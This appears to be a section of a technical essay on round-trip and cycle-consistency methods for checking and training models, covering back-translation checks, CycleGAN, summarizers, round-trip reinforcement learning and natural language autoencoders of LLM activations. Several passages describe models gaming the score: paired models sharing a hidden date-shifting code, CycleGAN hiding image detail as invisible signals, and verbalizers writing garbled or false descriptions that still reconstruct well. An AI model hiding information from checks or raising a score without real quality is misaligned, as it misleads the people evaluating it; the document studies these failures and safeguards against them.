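### Planting errors before trusting a check

Oksanen's method is also a good way to test a check before using it. The evaluator starts with outputs that people have confirmed are correct, plants one error in a copy of each, and runs the backward step. The error may survive, disappear, or get lost in a garbled sentence, and only survival counts as a clear detection. The test should use the same backward model and similarity measure as the real check, because either can hide an error. In Oksanen's study, a judging model often treated "must" and "should" as equivalent, which made fine-tuning appear to have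 done almost no harm.

Each type of error needs its own detection rate. The fine-tuned back-translator detected 67% of errors overall, but 93% of number errors and only 30% of weakened obligations. Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a check catches all $n$ planted errors, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the check misses less than about $3/n$ of such errors, which is 10% when $n$ is 30.

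The evaluator should also test the check on unaltered outputs and harmless edits. The program that caught every wrong number and unit in Oksanen's study also wrongly flagged 38% of harmless edits, such as a different thousands separator. Even a low rate of false alarms matters when errors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 passages contain an error, and all the alerts on Oksanen's unaltered text were false, back-translation with the released model would catch about nine of the ten errors but raise nearly 250 alerts. The fine-tuned checker would also catch about nine, but with about 43 alerts.

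Planted errors may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Some of Oksanen's were implausible, such as an instruction to transport people on a machine, and a backward model may be more likely to correct a sentence that makes no sense. Real mistakes from earlier work are therefore worth adding where available.

### Comparing the output with the source directly

Comparing the output directly with its source also avoids the backward step's errors. *Bridging language barriers in developing valid health policy research tools* warns that back-translation can perpetuate or create errors, and recommends having a committee compare the original with the translation. Models can also make this comparison, as Oksanen's checker did.

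A round trip may add little to simpler checks. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* compared back-translation with a simpler score, based on how unusual each Pali source was and how far its English translation differed from other translations. The two were almost equally good at ranking translations with major errors above the rest (0.824 and 0.820, where guessing would give 0.5). If reviewers could read only a fifth of the translations, back-translation would have led them to 139 major errors and the simpler score to 147. Only 11 of the errors found by back-translation would have been missed by the simpler score.

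Direct comparison can be less reliable than a round trip. For formal versions of English requirements, blind back-translation was more accurate on average than a direct judge, although it let more wrong statements through in some languages. Models also judge text unreliably in languages with little training data. The backward model has to understand those languages too, but its mistakes appear in English, where a reader might notice them.

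When both methods are available, the evaluator can test them on the same planted errors and keep the one that catches more at an acceptable rate of false alarms. If they catch different errors, running both may be worthwhile.

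## Training models on the round-trip score

Developers can use the round-trip score to train a model without reference answers. They have the model write several outputs for each source, score each one by round trip, and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. After this training, a high score is weaker evidence of quality, because the model may have learned to raise the score in ways that don't help a reader.

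Training two models together on only the round-trip score could lead them to share a convention that makes the summary wrong without lowering the score. For example, one model could add ten days to every date when it summarizes the museum notice, and the other could subtract ten days when it rebuilds the notice. The summary would give the opening date as 14 May, but the reconstruction would give the original date of 4 May, and the round trip would be perfect. Two ordinary models are unlikely to share such a convention, because both learned what dates mean from text that people wrote.

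The score itself can't prevent this. Let $\pi$ be any reversible rewriting of outputs. If the forward model applies it and the backward model undoes it, then

$$F'(x)=\pi(F(x)),\qquad B'(y)=B(\pi^{-1}(y)),\qquad B'(F'(x)) = B(F(x)).$$

Every reconstruction stays the same, so the score does too. Something else has to keep the output readable and true.

### From translation to images

Developers first used back-translation to make training data rather than to score outputs. To train an English-to-German translator, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) machine-translated German text into English, then trained the translator with the machine's English as the input and the original German as the correct answer. Mistakes in the English do limited harm, because the German that the translator learns to produce was written by people.

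Dual learning, which Di He, Yingce Xia and colleagues introduced in 2016, made the round trip itself the objective. One model translates an English sentence $x$ into French, giving $y$, and a second model translates it back. The reward for the French sentence is, in essence,

$$r(y) = \alpha\,\log p_{\text{French}}(y) + (1-\alpha)\,\log p(x\mid y).$$

The first term comes from a separate French language model and is high for fluent French, so it penalizes gibberish but not a fluent sentence that means something else. The second is high if the backward translator assigns the original English a high probability. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

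Lample and colleagues (2018) used round trips to train translators without any matched pairs of sentences. They also trained the models to repair sentences with missing or shuffled words. They used a *discriminator*, a model trained to distinguish two kinds of data, to make the internal representations of the two languages more similar.

CycleGAN, the image translator by Zhu and colleagues, combines similar ingredients. With $F$ for the mapping from horses to zebras and $B$ for the mapping back, its *cycle-consistency loss* is

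$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\lVert B(F(x))-x\rVert_1\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\lVert F(B(y))-y\rVert_1\big].$$

The first term adds up the pixel differences between a horse photograph and its reconstruction. The second does the same for a zebra photograph that goes the other way. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(F,D_Y) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(B,D_X) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}},$$

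with $\lambda = 10$ in the experiments. The other two terms involve discriminators. $D_Y$ estimates the probability that an image is a real zebra photograph, and its term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(F,D_Y) = \mathbb{E}_{y}[\log D_Y(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1-D_Y(F(x)))].$$

The discriminator learns to make this term large by telling real zebras from generated ones, while $F$ learns to make it small by producing images that pass as real. $D_X$ likewise learns to tell real horses from generated ones.

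Zhu and colleagues also tested each part of the objective separately, using street photographs and maps that label each pixel as road, car, building and so on. With the cycle loss alone, the model labeled 10% of pixels correctly, compared with 58% for the full objective. With the discriminators alone, it reached 53% but produced identical label maps whatever the photograph showed. The discriminators make the result look like a label map, and the cycle loss ties it to a particular photograph. Using both still doesn't guarantee correct labels. The full model sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings, a change that can be reversed to rebuild the photograph, like the shifted dates.

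### A photograph stored in a map

Zhu and colleagues noticed that reconstructions stayed close to the originals even when the intermediate image, such as a street map made from an aerial photograph, should have contained much less detail. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) explained why in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*. They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the area as solid gray, yet the reconstruction had the dots in the right places.

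The generated map contained the information as color variations too faint to see. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast, patterns appeared in regions that had looked empty. A real map treated the same way showed no such patterns.

To test whether the reconstruction depended on this signal, they added random noise to the generated maps and measured how much the rebuilt photographs changed. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, which a viewer would not notice, had nearly the largest effect they observed. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which alters broad areas instead of individual pixels, had very little effect. The backward model therefore relied mainly on the faint signal rather than on the visible roads and buildings.

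Many photographs correspond to one map, since a map doesn't show the color of a roof or the position of each tree. A model can't recover those details from a map with no hidden data, but the cycle loss penalizes it for failing to reproduce them. The model can satisfy both the cycle loss and the discriminator by hiding the details invisibly in the map. Summarization has the same mismatch, because a summary also leaves out details that are needed to rebuild its source.

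### Summarizers trained to rebuild their sources

Liu, Chung and Ren (2019), in *SummAE*, trained a summarizer on five-sentence stories without any example summaries. An encoder turns a sentence or a story into a vector, and a decoder rebuilds the text from that vector. To get a summary, they encode a story and set the decoder to produce one sentence.

In one story, Jason hears that the day will be sunny, packs swimsuits and drives the kids to the beach, where they play for two hours. A person summarized it as "Jason took the kids swimming at the beach on a sunny day." SummAE generated a sentence in which Jason "listened to the weather to be the coolest and fun day", then went to the beach and got ready. The sentence uses some of the story's words but is ungrammatical and leaves out the kids.

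The reconstruction objective caused two other problems. A story's first sentence was the most useful one for rebuilding the rest, so the vector tended to store too much of that sentence and too little of the others. The team countered this by shuffling the sentences in some stories and training the model to restore the order. The encoder could also place stories and single sentences in separate regions of the vector space, and the decoder then wrote a whole paragraph when instructed to write one sentence. Adding a discriminator trained to tell the two kinds of vector apart helped prevent this, though some versions of the model did better without it.

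In SummAE, the decoder rebuilds the story from the vector, so the summary sentence doesn't need to contain the information required to rebuild it. SEQ3, by Baziotis and colleagues (2019), uses words instead of a vector. One model shortens a sentence, and a second rebuilds the original from the short version. A pretrained language model penalizes improbable wording, as in dual learning. Without that penalty, the first model could produce any string of words that helped the second rebuild the sentence.

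Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor*, give up on ordinary words in the middle. Their compressor writes in new symbols called Z-tokens, which have no meaning until training gives them one. A length penalty discourages it from using too many or too few:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{len}} = \Big(\frac{K}{N}-\frac{1}{r}\Big)^2,$$

where $N$ is the length of the text, $K$ the number of Z-tokens and $r$ the target compression ratio. Two sentences about a government's economic reforms shared some Z-tokens although their wording differed, but the same Z-token can also yield different text in different contexts. GPT-4's compressed stories were hard to read because the prompt allowed it, whereas these codes have no reading at all apart from the decompressor. That is acceptable for saving memory, which is the purpose here, but not for a summary.

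### Round trips as a reward

Recent work mostly starts with models that already do the task well and uses the round trip to improve them. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) trained translation models for six languages, including Wolof and Central Aymara, using only English sentences. The model translates each sentence into the other language and back, and the reward is the similarity between the original and back-translated English, measured by chrF++, a form of chrF that also counts matching words.

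Their training method, GRPO, compares several samples for the same source. Sample $i$ has reward $R_i$ and *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If four samples score 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the last sample more likely and the first less likely. The calculation uses only the scores, so a sample that leaves a difficult word in English could get the same advantage as one that translates it correctly.

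Attia and Fikri therefore compared the translations with human references not used in training. The average chrF++ score over the six languages rose from 33.5 to 36.5 for a model with 600 million parameters and from 35.5 to 38.2 for one with 1.3 billion. Sennrich and colleagues' method reached 36.2 and 38.4, but it needs text in the other language. To check for nonsense, Attia and Fikri also had separate language models estimate how probable the translations were. The estimated probability rose for five languages and fell slightly for Bhojpuri. These results are good evidence that the translations improved, at least in a short training run of two passes over 6,000 sentences.

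In chemistry, the round trip can come close to testing the task itself. *Retrosynthesis* means finding starting materials that would produce a given molecule, and a backward model can predict what the proposed materials would produce. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, found that one chemical language model, ChemDFM, recovered the original molecule in only 3.2% of such trips, and another, LlaSMol, in 53.5%. They then trained models with the reward

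$$r(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_{\phi}(x_i\mid x_{<i},\,y) + \alpha\,F(y).$$

The first term is the average log-probability of the source's $L$ tokens given the output. $F(y)$ is 1 if the output has a valid format and 0 otherwise. Kong and colleagues set $\alpha$ so high that an invalid output can't score higher than a valid one. They report that this prevents the model from simply returning its input. The backward model $\phi$ starts as a copy of the forward model and stays fixed while the forward model learns.

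Exact-match consistency improved by up to 52%, and performance on the main tasks by up to 55%. The gain on the main tasks matters more, because training on consistency should raise consistency whether or not the model gets better at chemistry.

For image captions, the backward model generates an image from the caption. Hagiwara, Mukuta and Harada (2019), in *End-to-End Learning Using Cycle Consistency for Image-to-Caption Transformations*, trained captioners with and without a cycle-consistency loss, and crowdworkers who compared the results favored the one trained with it. *CycleCap* (2026), which fine-tunes captioners directly on cycle consistency, describes two other approaches. CyclePref has 11 existing models caption each image, ranks the captions by how well Stable Diffusion 3 recreates the image from them, and uses the rankings as training data. RICO compares the original and recreated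 images and has GPT-4o revise the caption to fix the differences. Ranking captions from existing models optimizes the score less strongly than training on it directly, because none of those models has learned to write for that image generator.

### Describing a model's internal state

The most closely studied use of a reconstruction reward has a source that people can't read. An *activation* is a long list of numbers that represents a language model's internal state at one point in a text. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a way to put activations into words. A *verbalizer* turns an activation $h$ into a text $y$, and a *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation $\hat{h}$. Both start as copies of the model under study, and they train together to minimize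 $\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2$. They report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$ scores 0.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the verbalizer's text became garbled while FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore begin with a *warm start*, in which the verbalizer and reconstructor learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty also keeps the verbalizer's word choices close to what they were after the warm start. FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

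When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts, but not the answers, into English.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a hidden code by altering the descriptions, as Chu and colleagues had done with maps. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, then ran the reconstructor again. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The information must therefore be mostly in the descriptions' meaning, not their exact wording.

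The researchers also tested whether editing a description would change the model's behavior. While Claude was writing a couplet, the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference to Claude's own activation made the second line end in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is better evidence than a high FVE because the outcome doesn't depend on the reconstruction score.

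But a substantial share of the descriptions' claims about the text the model was reading were false at every stage of training, and the researchers could check only those claims. For Claude Opus 4.6, *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for names and 24% for details.

That study, from the MATS research program, tested whether good reconstruction requires true statements. It trained two verbalizers for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One began training on Claude's normal summaries, and the other on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. For a text about a workshop on Latin American textiles, one false summary placed the craft's origin in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

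| Warm start | FVE after training | True claims before training | True claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two verbalizers reconstruct almost equally well, although one makes about ten times as many true claims. Training on reconstruction also made the normal verbalizer less truthful. False summaries may reconstruct well because they usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word matters most for rebuilding the activation. The falsehoods may also vary with the subject in ways the reconstructor can learn. Training did remove useless material. When Claude ended every summary with a demand to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 steps. The experiment used a small model and little data, so the percentages may not hold for larger models.

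Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, also argue that, in principle, a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly. They apply this to interventions too. Changing a description from "rewarded" to "penalized" changes Claude's answers, but this shows only that the internal state affects the choice, not that the state is a belief about rewards. Their objection is strongest for claims about what a model thinks, because the original text can't confirm or refute them.

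In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Scores on all their tests rose sharply in the first 100 steps of training. After that, the reconstruction reward kept rising, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or how the model had solved a mathematics problem, so a developer who watched only the reward would have trained for too long.

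### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to reward the task separately from the round-trip score. *Mending the Holes* (2026) deals with translation models that learn to exploit an automatic quality score. It adds checks that the output is in the right language and that its words correspond to words in the source. Similar checks could accompany a round-trip reward, and the word check would catch some fluent outputs unrelated to the source.

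A separate reward can have side effects, as Bazzani and Mossing found when they had Claude Opus 4.8 reward true claims and penalize false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, even though the instructions gave almost no credit for vague statements. For example, the original verbalizer attributed a Cornell notice about Korean classes to Berkeley and Loyola, while the supervised one called it an academic event, probably at a university. Using the extra reward only for the last 50 steps made claims substantially more accurate with little added vagueness, but it also made the descriptions less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the activations.

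Freezing the backward model, as Kong and colleagues did, prevents the two models from developing a code together, but the forward model can still learn to exploit the frozen model's weaknesses. Chu and colleagues showed this by holding a backward model fixed and adjusting a map until the model turned it into a photograph they had chosen. The changes to the map were invisible, and almost any starting map worked. Joint training had made their backward model unusually easy to exploit, so one that never trained on the round trip should be harder to exploit. Testing the finished outputs with a different backward model also helps, since a code that works with one model may fail with another.

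Paraphrasing the output before the backward step removes information that depends on exact wording. A developer could paraphrase during training as well as afterward, so that codes that rely on exact wording never earn a reward. But a paraphrase preserves false statements. If a verbalizer consistently writes about Portuguese fishing villages when the text is about Latin American textiles, the paraphrase will mention the villages too, and the reconstructor may still recover the right activation. Similarly, a paraphrase of the museum summary would keep the date of 14 May.

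Some of these tests also fail to detect copying, but a developer can measure how much copying contributes to the score. One of Bazzani and Mossing's verbalizers, which received activations from 12 consecutive positions, quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the original design. They trained a reconstructor on the text's last 12 tokens instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. The full system reached about 0.8, so quotation could account for much of its score.

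Human readers remain the best check on whether an output serves its purpose, provided they compare it with the source and not with the reconstruction. A developer can have them rate a small sample of outputs at regular intervals during training, keep those ratings out of the reward, and stop training when the ratings begin to fall while the round-trip score is still rising.
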